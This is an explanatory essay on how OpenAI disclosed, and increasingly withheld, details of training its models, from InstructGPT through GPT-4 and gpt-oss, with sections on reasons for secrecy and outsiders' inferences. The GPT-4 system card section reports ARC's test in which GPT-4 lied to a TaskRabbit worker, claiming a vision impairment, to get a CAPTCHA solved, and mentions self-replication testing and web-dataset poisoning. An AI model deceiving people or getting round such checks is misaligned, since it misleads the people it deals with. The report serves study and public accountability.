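In January 2022, OpenAI's announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* described this method and presented InstructGPT as the new default on the API. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the models on the API were updated versions that used the same human feedback and "a similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication.

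Many readers missed the footnote and assumed that text-davinci-002, the main model on the API for much of 2022, had gone through the reinforcement learning described in the paper. For months, some outside researchers attributed the model's odd behavior, such as giving nearly the same answer every time, to reinforcement learning.

In late 2022, OpenAI published a web page called "Model index for researchers", which explained how it had trained text-davinci-002. The model was trained to imitate answers written by people and answers from earlier models that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Contrary to earlier assumptions, OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning. The page also made the name GPT-3.5 public and revealed to customers that text-davinci-002 belonged to this newer series. OpenAI has since taken the page down, but an archived copy survives.

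A later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, called this "a pretty definitive case of lying" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the imitation method, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). One commenter disagreed that OpenAI had explicitly lied, but accepted that the documentation was easy to misread and that OpenAI as an organisation had done little to correct the misunderstanding. The commenter's view seems more accurate, because the footnote did disclose that the methods differed. But it didn't explain how, so a customer could have read the whole InstructGPT paper without learning how OpenAI had trained the model they were paying for.

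### ChatGPT: a blog post and no paper

At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released two more models in the same week. It sold the first, text-davinci-003, through the API. Unlike text-davinci-002, this model used reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to a Scale AI post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022). The second was ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2022) introduced in a blog post as a free "research preview".

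The post is a fair summary of the method. According to OpenAI, it trained ChatGPT in the same way as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reinforcement learning. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022 on Microsoft's Azure computers.

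OpenAI also disclosed some of ChatGPT's faults and their causes. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and said the model was wordy partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

OpenAI's post announcing ChatGPT has almost none of the numbers that the earlier papers had. It doesn't give the model's size, the amount or sources of its pre-training data, or the training compute. It also doesn't give the number of trainers, who they were, or how many conversations they wrote. Without the parameter and token counts, readers can't make even a rough estimate of the training compute. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had published most of the equivalent post-training figures for InstructGPT, but it released no paper on ChatGPT.

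## GPT-4, 2023: a technical report without the technical details

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report. It withheld details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar", a phrase that could cover almost any other detail. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons. When it announced ChatGPT, it had also left out the model's size, data and training compute, but without comment.

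Some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it. Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February, and Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed only later that it ran on GPT-4. Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues (2023), who had been trying to identify the Bing model, complained in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* that OpenAI's report "lacks almost all of the details necessary" to understand the model's design.

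### What OpenAI did disclose about making GPT-4

| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Transformer with 96 layers and a width of 12,288 | "Transformer-style" |
| Parameters | 175 billion | Not stated |
| Pre-training data | Five datasets, with sizes and shares | Public and licensed data, mostly from before late 2021 |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Not stated |
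| Hardware | V100 chips provided by Microsoft, number not stated | Microsoft Azure, chips not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | Not stated |

A few more facts are scattered through the GPT-4 report. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, and most of the data was in English. OpenAI added some questions from the training sets of two math benchmarks, GSM-8K and MATH, to the training data to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. It also used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain erotic text, and removed those documents from the pre-training data.

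OpenAI described post-training more fully, especially the parts meant to make the model safer. Human trainers wrote and ranked answers, much as they had for InstructGPT. OpenAI then added "rule-based reward models", in which a copy of GPT-4 uses written rules to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. The category determines an extra reward during reinforcement learning. The report includes a long example of such rules.

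To reduce false statements, OpenAI had GPT-4 list the errors in one of its own answers, rewrite the answer without them, and check the new version, up to five times. OpenAI then used the original and corrected answers as a pair to train the reward model. Another laboratory could try both techniques from these descriptions. But OpenAI didn't say how many trainers or training prompts it used for GPT-4, although it had given those numbers for InstructGPT. It said only that its workers received "a market wage".

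### Exam results and contamination checks

Test results take up much of the main text. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated US bar exam, around the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. OpenAI also included poor results, such as a rating below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

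In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice exams before reinforcement learning from human feedback and 74.0% after. Its ability on these exams therefore came almost entirely from pre-training, the stage OpenAI disclosed least about.

To find test questions in the pre-training data, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from both, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and searched the data for them. It flagged a question if any of the three appeared, then scored the model again without the flagged questions. For the exams, it reported the lower of the two scores.

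| Test | Questions flagged | Score on all questions | Score without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 0% | 298 out of 400 | 298 out of 400 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 82% | 72.7% | 60.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| GRE Writing (graduate admission) | 100% | 4 out of 6 | None |

OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall, and most of the figures support this. The large drop in the English Literature score is only weak evidence against that conclusion, because just 10 of the 55 questions remained after the flagged ones were removed. The HumanEval result is more striking, because the check flagged a quarter of its hand-written problems less than two years after OpenAI released them.

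OpenAI acknowledged that its search for test questions in GPT-4's training data would miss a question if the wording differed slightly, and that it hadn't explicitly checked the post-training data. It also admitted that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally got into the training data, and it dropped those results. GPT-4 had trained on questions from GSM-8K, so OpenAI advised readers not to treat its 92% score on that benchmark as a measure of how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of problem. These admissions are useful, but readers can't repeat any of the checks without the training data.

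### Predicting GPT-4's performance

The main scientific result in the report is that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. OpenAI fitted this formula:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the final loss. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and b is negative because loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with no more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately shortly after training began, without using any results from that run. It measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

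OpenAI made a similar prediction for HumanEval, using models with up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report graphs only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was close. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

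The graphs show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, with GPT-4 itself at 1. This is enough to show that the method worked, but it hides the amount of compute. Suppose that training GPT-4 took K FLOP and that a smaller model used a fraction x of that amount. Then C = Kx, and the formula becomes:

L = a(Kx)ᵇ + c = (aKᵇ)xᵇ + c

The unknown K only changes the constant in front of xᵇ, so a curve of the same form fits the graph for any value of K. OpenAI didn't publish the fitted constants either. Kucharavy and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 has about 17 trillion or 1.1 trillion parameters, depending on the design they assumed.

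A forecast like this could help a developer prepare for a model's abilities before training it, and OpenAI presented it as a contribution to safety. The company said it hoped to register predictions before future large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same. For GPT-4, however, it published the predictions only alongside the results, and readers can't recalculate the loss because the code the model was tested on is private.

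### The first system card for a GPT model

More than half of the 98 pages are a system card. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited over 50 outside experts to look for dangerous or harmful behaviour in the model, a practice known as red-teaming. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. OpenAI named many of them and acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which would have affected what they looked for.

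The card compares an early version of GPT-4, trained to follow instructions but with few safeguards, with the version OpenAI launched. When asked where to buy unlicensed guns, the early version named websites, which OpenAI redacted. The launch version refused. In some examples, the safeguards failed. When a user asked for an antisemitic statement that Twitter wouldn't remove, the launch version wrote one.

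OpenAI warned that it had hand-picked these examples, so they don't show how often either version misbehaved. The main safety statistics instead compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82% less likely to answer requests for forbidden content, and it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI didn't publish the full set of prompts behind the 82% figure.

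The GPT-4 system card also includes findings that were awkward for OpenAI. Red-teamers found that GPT-4 could save several hours of research on some questions about unconventional weapons, though it often made mistakes. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would each reduce the effect.

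The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether several early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves. It didn't have the final version, which had a longer context length and was sometimes better at solving problems, and it couldn't train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own further training before anyone could reliably judge the launched model, but OpenAI released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

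The card's best-known example comes from ARC's work. GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later reproduced most of the exchange, including important details missing from the card. GPT-4 had been instructed to hire someone on TaskRabbit. A researcher operated the web browser for it, and when it got stuck, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but the second CAPTCHA expired before it could use the worker's answer, and the researcher ended the test. Someone who read only the card would probably have thought GPT-4 was more independent and more successful than it was.

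### The reception

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, defended the report the day after its release in an interview for James Vincent's Verge article *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that nearly everyone at OpenAI had worked for a very long time to develop GPT-4, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but expected that to change as models became more capable.

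Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," Sutskever replied. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to be extremely powerful, and predicted that everyone would find this obvious within a few years. In his 2016 email to Musk, he had already expected OpenAI to become less open, though his answer to Vincent suggests a change of mind. He also didn't distinguish between releasing a model and describing it, although OpenAI had described GPT-3 without releasing it.

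His prediction didn't hold even inside OpenAI. In January 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed.

Many researchers objected to OpenAI presenting the report as science. In VentureBeat's interview *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research*, William Falcon, who created a widely used programming tool for AI research, accepted that a company had every right to protect its product from copying. He objected that OpenAI had published something that looked like an academic paper but gave readers "no way to validate" its benchmark results. He hadn't objected in the same way to ChatGPT, which came without a paper. David Picard, a French AI researcher, tweeted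 that the report had "no technical information whatsoever", although it does include scaling results and an account of post-training.

Falcon's point about benchmarks is partly right. Outsiders could test GPT-4 on new questions once they had access to it, and OpenAI released software called Evals to help them. But they couldn't tell how much of a published score came from training on the same questions or very similar ones, so they had to rely on OpenAI's own contamination checks.

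Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI was more concerned about people who would use the model. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that training data shapes a model's biases, and that people need to know those biases to decide where not to use it. He told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had trained without any experience of snow. He also thought OpenAI's record gave little reason for trust, because it had used Reddit votes to choose GPT-2's training text. Nomic had mapped OpenWebText, the public imitation of that dataset, and Schmidt said it was easy to find awful material in it.

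When asked for the data, Sutskever said that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. He agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access to do so. Such access helps researchers find biases in the model's answers, but it doesn't meet Schmidt's request to know what went into the model.

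Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more sympathetic. She told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that individual companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. She wanted agreed rules, and independent third parties to examine the risks.

### The promise to inform third parties

Immediately after stating that it would withhold details, OpenAI wrote that it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties". These parties would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosing more. OpenAI didn't name them, set a date or promise to publish their advice.

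A year later, OpenAI had disclosed little more publicly. In May 2024, the Foundation Model Transparency Index's report on GPT-4 gave OpenAI no points for disclosing the size or sources of the data, the training compute, or the amount or type of hardware. It also recorded no disclosed way for outsiders to inspect the data. OpenAI earned points for describing its filter for erotic text, its protections for data workers and the stages of training. These scores don't show whether OpenAI kept its promise, because it could have shared the details with advisers privately.

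## Why developers withhold: competition, safety and legal risk

OpenAI gave the same two reasons, competition and safety, for withholding all of GPT-4's size, data, training method and compute. Xu and Mustafaraj thought it unrealistic to expect full disclosure from a company with intellectual property to protect, and warned that malicious users could exploit too much openness to find a model's weak points. But size, data, training method and compute differ a lot in who could use them and for what.

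| Item | What a rival gains | What a misuser gains | What others lose by not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | A starting point for its own design | Nothing | Customers lose a guide to running costs |
| Training compute | An idea of the budget it needs | Nothing | Researchers can't estimate energy use or compare scale |
| Data sources | Leads to good data | Places to plant harmful text | Rights-holders can't tell whether their work is in the data |
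| Data mixture | Proportions that took many experiments to find | Almost nothing | Researchers can't trace a bias to its source |
| Training recipe | Methods it can copy | Little, without a data centre | Researchers can't repeat the work |

Rivals have used published parameter counts. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used GPT-3's published figures to argue that OpenAI had made the model too large and trained it on too little text. GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, while their experiments suggested about 20. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. Publishing these figures helped a competitor, but it also let the whole field, including OpenAI, learn from an expensive mistake.

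Secrecy about training compute is harder to justify, because rivals can't learn from the total how to use that compute. Wan and colleagues point out that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6.00 × 10²³ FLOP) and energy use in 2024, but disclosed neither in 2025. A developer might reasonably withhold the compute figure to keep rivals from working out the model's size, but only if the size is worth hiding.

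Publishing a list of data sources carries some risk of misuse. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses had expired, so for about $60 an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The attack works only if the attacker has the exact list of addresses and a developer downloads the pages after the attacker buys them. It can't affect a model that has finished training, and naming broad sources, such as a book collection or a news publisher, helps an attacker very little.

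The proportions of each source in the training data are more useful to a rival than the sources' names. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used a small model to choose the proportions, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting mixture. That model needed 2.6 times fewer training steps to match the accuracy of one trained on the standard mixture. Good proportions give a developer an advantage, and a rival could copy them from a single table.

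The training recipe is probably the most valuable information OpenAI could withhold, but OpenAI wants others to copy parts of it. The GPT-4 report left out the learning rate but described the rule-based rewards that taught the model when to refuse requests.

### The competition argument

Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he argues that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. Developers spend much of their money on experiments that fail. If a developer published the methods that worked, a rival could skip the failed experiments, pay only for the final training run, and sell a similar product for less. Investors would then have little reason to fund the next round of experiments. Patents offer weak protection, because outsiders can't easily see which methods a company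 used in training.

Staff also move between AI companies, and California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, left to help found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take trade secrets.

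The competitors best placed to use a company's secret can often hire someone who knows it. Companies can respond by guarding whatever they still can. Authors, academics and customers do not have the option of hiring insiders, so withholding tends to keep information from them for longer than from rivals.

### How quickly others caught up

If publication were what let rivals catch up, they should have matched GPT-3 sooner than the models OpenAI said little about. The opposite happened.

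| OpenAI model | What OpenAI disclosed about making it | Similar model whose developer shared the weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Most of the design, data and training | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Very little | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Very little | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

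Whether models count as "similar" depends on the choice of tests, and Meta gave the OPT-175B weights only to researchers who applied for them. Companies that kept their weights private were faster. AI21 Labs released a model of about GPT-3's size after 15 months, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 after 12. Even so, the trend is hard to explain if rivals mainly lacked published papers. Meta trained OPT on 992 A100 chips, and few organisations in 2020 both had that much hardware and wanted to use it for a language model, though many did by 2024.

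The table can't show how fast rivals would have matched GPT-4 if OpenAI had published how it built the model. They might have needed six months. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it did disclose that it had used reinforcement learning to train the chain of thought, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. This gave other laboratories an important clue about what to try, even though OpenAI hid the chain of thought itself, partly to prevent distillation.

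In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) describes as open-source. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, judged it "pretty much on par with the best public models of Q1 2026" in his coding sessions, and doubted that distillation could explain its performance. If he is right, secrecy and much higher spending together kept the leading developers about half a year ahead.

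### DeepSeek publishes a method

OpenAI hadn't explained how it trained o1 when the Chinese developer DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper detailing how to build a comparable model. The method starts from DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

In the simplest experiment, DeepSeek gave the model problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics and coding. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. A correct final answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning in the right format. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others in its group:

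advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct, and that a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Because answers are compared with their own average, the method doesn't need a second large model to estimate how good each one is, so it takes less computation.

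The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek changed the training for the released model, R1. It added a few thousand worked examples at the start, about 800,000 selected examples later, and a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for a version of o1 from the month before.

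DeepSeek even described two approaches that had failed, which is the kind of knowledge that counts as most valuable under the competition argument. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported using the paper to reproduce the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30. DeepSeek later put the cost of the reinforcement learning and related steps at $294,000, on top of roughly $5.6 million for V3. These figures cover only the final runs, at assumed rental prices.

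It is less clear that OpenAI could have done the same without hurting its own position. A company that is catching up, as DeepSeek was, can gain users, recruits and a reputation from a famous paper without giving up a lead, but OpenAI had a lead to lose. DeepSeek also withheld much of its data. The V3 report gives a total of 14.8 trillion training tokens but doesn't name the main sources, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the missing data and training code.

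IBM discloses more about its data, and its score of 95 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index shows that a large company can publish most of what OpenAI withholds. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers want to know what went into a model, and its models don't compete with OpenAI's strongest. Wan and colleagues found that companies that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. They concluded that disclosure mostly depends on how much priority a company gives it, rather than on pressures that all developers face, though the difference between business and consumer companies suggests that customers' demands matter too.

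### The safety argument

OpenAI's models now have capabilities that make the case for withholding some information much stronger than it was for GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra can, given suitable tools, find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human direction. Anyone with Astra's weights could remove its safeguards, and OpenAI couldn't take the weights back. Ball made a broader version of this argument about Kimi K3, calling open development a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", but added that he might accept open weights at K3's level of risk.

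These arguments are about releasing a model's weights. Knowing a model's parameter count, or that 8% of its data was books, doesn't help anyone write malware.

A more serious safety argument for withholding the training recipe is that a published method could save a careless laboratory a year of work, leaving everyone a year less to prepare for what that laboratory builds. This argument depends on the same facts as the competition argument, and it is only as strong as the delay that secrecy causes. Because it also gives a company a public-spirited reason to do what it would want to do anyway, outsiders have grounds to ask for evidence.

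Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, suggest judging each case by whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well they could use it, and whether defenders could turn it into an effective fix. Publishing a software flaw often helps defence because the software's maker can write a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, since there may be no patch that stops people from being deceived by fake messages.

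More recent work asks how much risk a release adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to open-weight models. It found that most studies of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons were too weak to show how much risk the models added, because they didn't properly compare the models with web searches and other existing tools. The added risk could therefore be small or large, and models have become far more capable since.

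A developer can describe how it filters dangerous material from training data while keeping the list of removed documents private. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes removing text on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of further training. Publishing the technique helped defence because other developers can copy it. A list of the removed documents, however, would direct people who want to cause harm to the dangerous material.

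### Legal risk

Critics have suggested copyright as a further reason for OpenAI to withhold details of GPT-4, because a developer that names its training sources may give evidence to people who want to sue. OpenAI didn't mention copyright when it explained its decision, but it told a British parliamentary committee that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be impossible. A full list of its sources would therefore include such material.

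Plaintiffs have used developers' publications in lawsuits. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model named a collection called Books3 as a data source. That July, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden cited the paper in a complaint against Meta. OpenAI's account of GPT-3 was far vaguer, but the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad still used it in another complaint. They estimated from the size of Books2 that it held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered so many.

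Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit brought by authors. That case was about pirated copies, so it gives developers a reason to hide pirated sources but not licensed ones.

The clearest evidence that a developer withheld sources for legal reasons concerns Meta. In an internal email that became public through the Kadrey case, a product director listed "mitigations" for using LibGen, a large library of pirated books, including not disclosing that Meta had trained on it. Meta's Llama 2 paper, released 11 days after the writers sued, no longer named its datasets. Meta had presumably written most of the paper by then, so the lawsuit itself probably didn't cause the change.

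No comparable email from OpenAI has become public, so the evidence about the company is circumstantial. The best evidence is how long it has stayed silent about Books1 and Books2. OpenAI's lawyers have said in court that it deleted both datasets in 2022 because it no longer used them, yet it has still not published a description of either. Commercial secrets lose their value as models age, and a rival would gain almost nothing in 2026 from knowing what the datasets contained. The safety argument for hiding them was never strong. A copyright claim over an old dataset, however, can remain expensive for years. Habit, or a general policy of saying nothing about data, could also explain the silence.

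### gpt-oss as a test case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and sell them. The release is a useful test of OpenAI's reasons for withholding information, because the company had already decided to give the models themselves to rivals and potential misusers.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two models' design in more detail than any OpenAI document on a GPT model since the GPT-3 paper. Both models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many parallel sub-networks (experts) and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

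| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Width | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used for each token | 4 | 4 |
| Total parameters | 116.83 billion | 20.91 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 5.13 billion | 3.61 billion |
| Size of the weights file | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Training time on H100 chips | 2.1 million chip-hours | Slightly over a tenth of that |

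Readers can check some of these figures. The model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and uses one table to turn tokens into numbers and another to turn them back. Each table is 201,088 × 2,880, so together they hold 1.16 billion parameters, which matches the card.

OpenAI had little choice about most of this, since nobody can run a model without knowing its design. The training time is different. It isn't visible in the weights, and OpenAI published it anyway. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so:

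training compute ≈ 2.1 million × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × utilisation ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁴ × utilisation

The card doesn't give utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that went into useful work. At 20% to 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.5 to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about five to ten times the compute for GPT-3.

The card gives the size of the training data only as "trillions of tokens". Dividing the estimated training compute by six times the 5.13 billion parameters used for each token gives roughly 50 to 100 trillion tokens. That looks too high, given that Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models the same year. Utilisation may have been lower than assumed, or the 2.1 million hours may include reinforcement learning, when chips spend much of their time generating text.

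The card says almost nothing else about the data. The text had "a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge" and ran to June 2024. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially on dangerous biology, with filters it had built for GPT-4o. The card doesn't name any sources or say what share of the data each made up. It describes post-training in only slightly more detail, saying that OpenAI used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3, one of its reasoning models, on "a wide range of problems from coding, math, science, and more".

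Fear of misuse can't explain most of these gaps. OpenAI considered releasing the weights riskier than offering a model through its API, because attackers could train them further. To test this risk, it trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. Its safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" rating in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model came close to this version on most of the biological tests. Having accepted the risk of releasing the weights, OpenAI could hardly argue that it would be too dangerous to name a few publishers or give the share of code in the training data.

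Competition explains fairly well why OpenAI withheld details of gpt-oss's post-training, because o3 was still a commercial product and a full recipe for gpt-oss would have revealed much of o3's. Competition may also explain why the model card omits the data mixture. It is a weaker explanation for why the card doesn't name the data sources, which legal risk explains at least as well. The card doesn't give a reason for omitting the mixture or the sources.

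In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss trained to check content against rules that the user writes. OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes several GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models but no open-weight language model.

### Motives in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk alleged in his lawsuit that OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret for commercial reasons and not for safety, as The Decoder reported. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI feared that Musk was using the case to gather intelligence on its technology, and asked the court to supervise his document requests especially closely. This concern was reasonable, since Musk was by then running a competitor, and it fits with what Sutskever had said about GPT-4 a year earlier.

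The court never decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty to be open. Musk claimed that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source. In January 2026 the judge called the evidence on this claim unclear and let the case go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted this advisory finding the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

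Court documents show that in 2022 OpenAI's leaders were worried about Stability AI, which released open models. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes texts in which Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a sideshow and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wanted to bring the technology to as many developers as possible, partly to set standards and partly for "maintaining lead, reducing competition". She objected to rushing out a model merely because Stability was about to release a similar one.

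On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed the board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). He wanted to do it before Stability or anyone else did, and wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models". He also expected it to make fundraising harder for newcomers.

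These messages show that OpenAI's leaders judged openness partly by its effect on competitors and saw giving a model away as one way to stay ahead. The messages concern releasing weights and don't mention GPT-4's size or data, so they don't prove why OpenAI withheld those details five months later. OpenAI didn't release a model like the one Altman proposed until gpt-oss, almost three years after the messages.

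## What outsiders have worked out about the undisclosed models

OpenAI hasn't published the size, training compute or data mixture of GPT-4 or of the GPT models it has sold since, but outsiders have learned some of this information. Researchers have worked out parts of it from files and scores that OpenAI gives its customers, journalists have published leaks, and authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI and searched its training data. The findings range from nearly certain to little better than informed guesses.

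### What the tokenizers reveal

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers so that customers, who pay by the token, can estimate their bills. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that anyone can use the tokenizers to estimate what kinds of text OpenAI built them from.

OpenAI builds its tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes (in English, single characters) and counts how often each neighbouring pair occurs in a large sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats until it has as many tokens as the developer wants. The published file lists the merges in order, so each entry shows which pair was the most common in the sample at that point. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in code and rare in prose.

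Each merge therefore limits what the sample could have contained. Suppose that a sample holds only English and code, and that three pairs occur this often:

| Pair | Per million bytes of English | Per million bytes of code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20,000 |
| i + n | 12,000 | 4,000 |

Let e be the share of English. If the tokenizer merged "th" before the semicolon pair, then "th" was at least as common:

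30,000e + 5,000(1 − e) ≥ 20,000(1 − e), so e ≥ 33%

If it then merged the semicolon pair before "in":

20,000(1 − e) ≥ 12,000e + 4,000(1 − e), so e ≤ 57%

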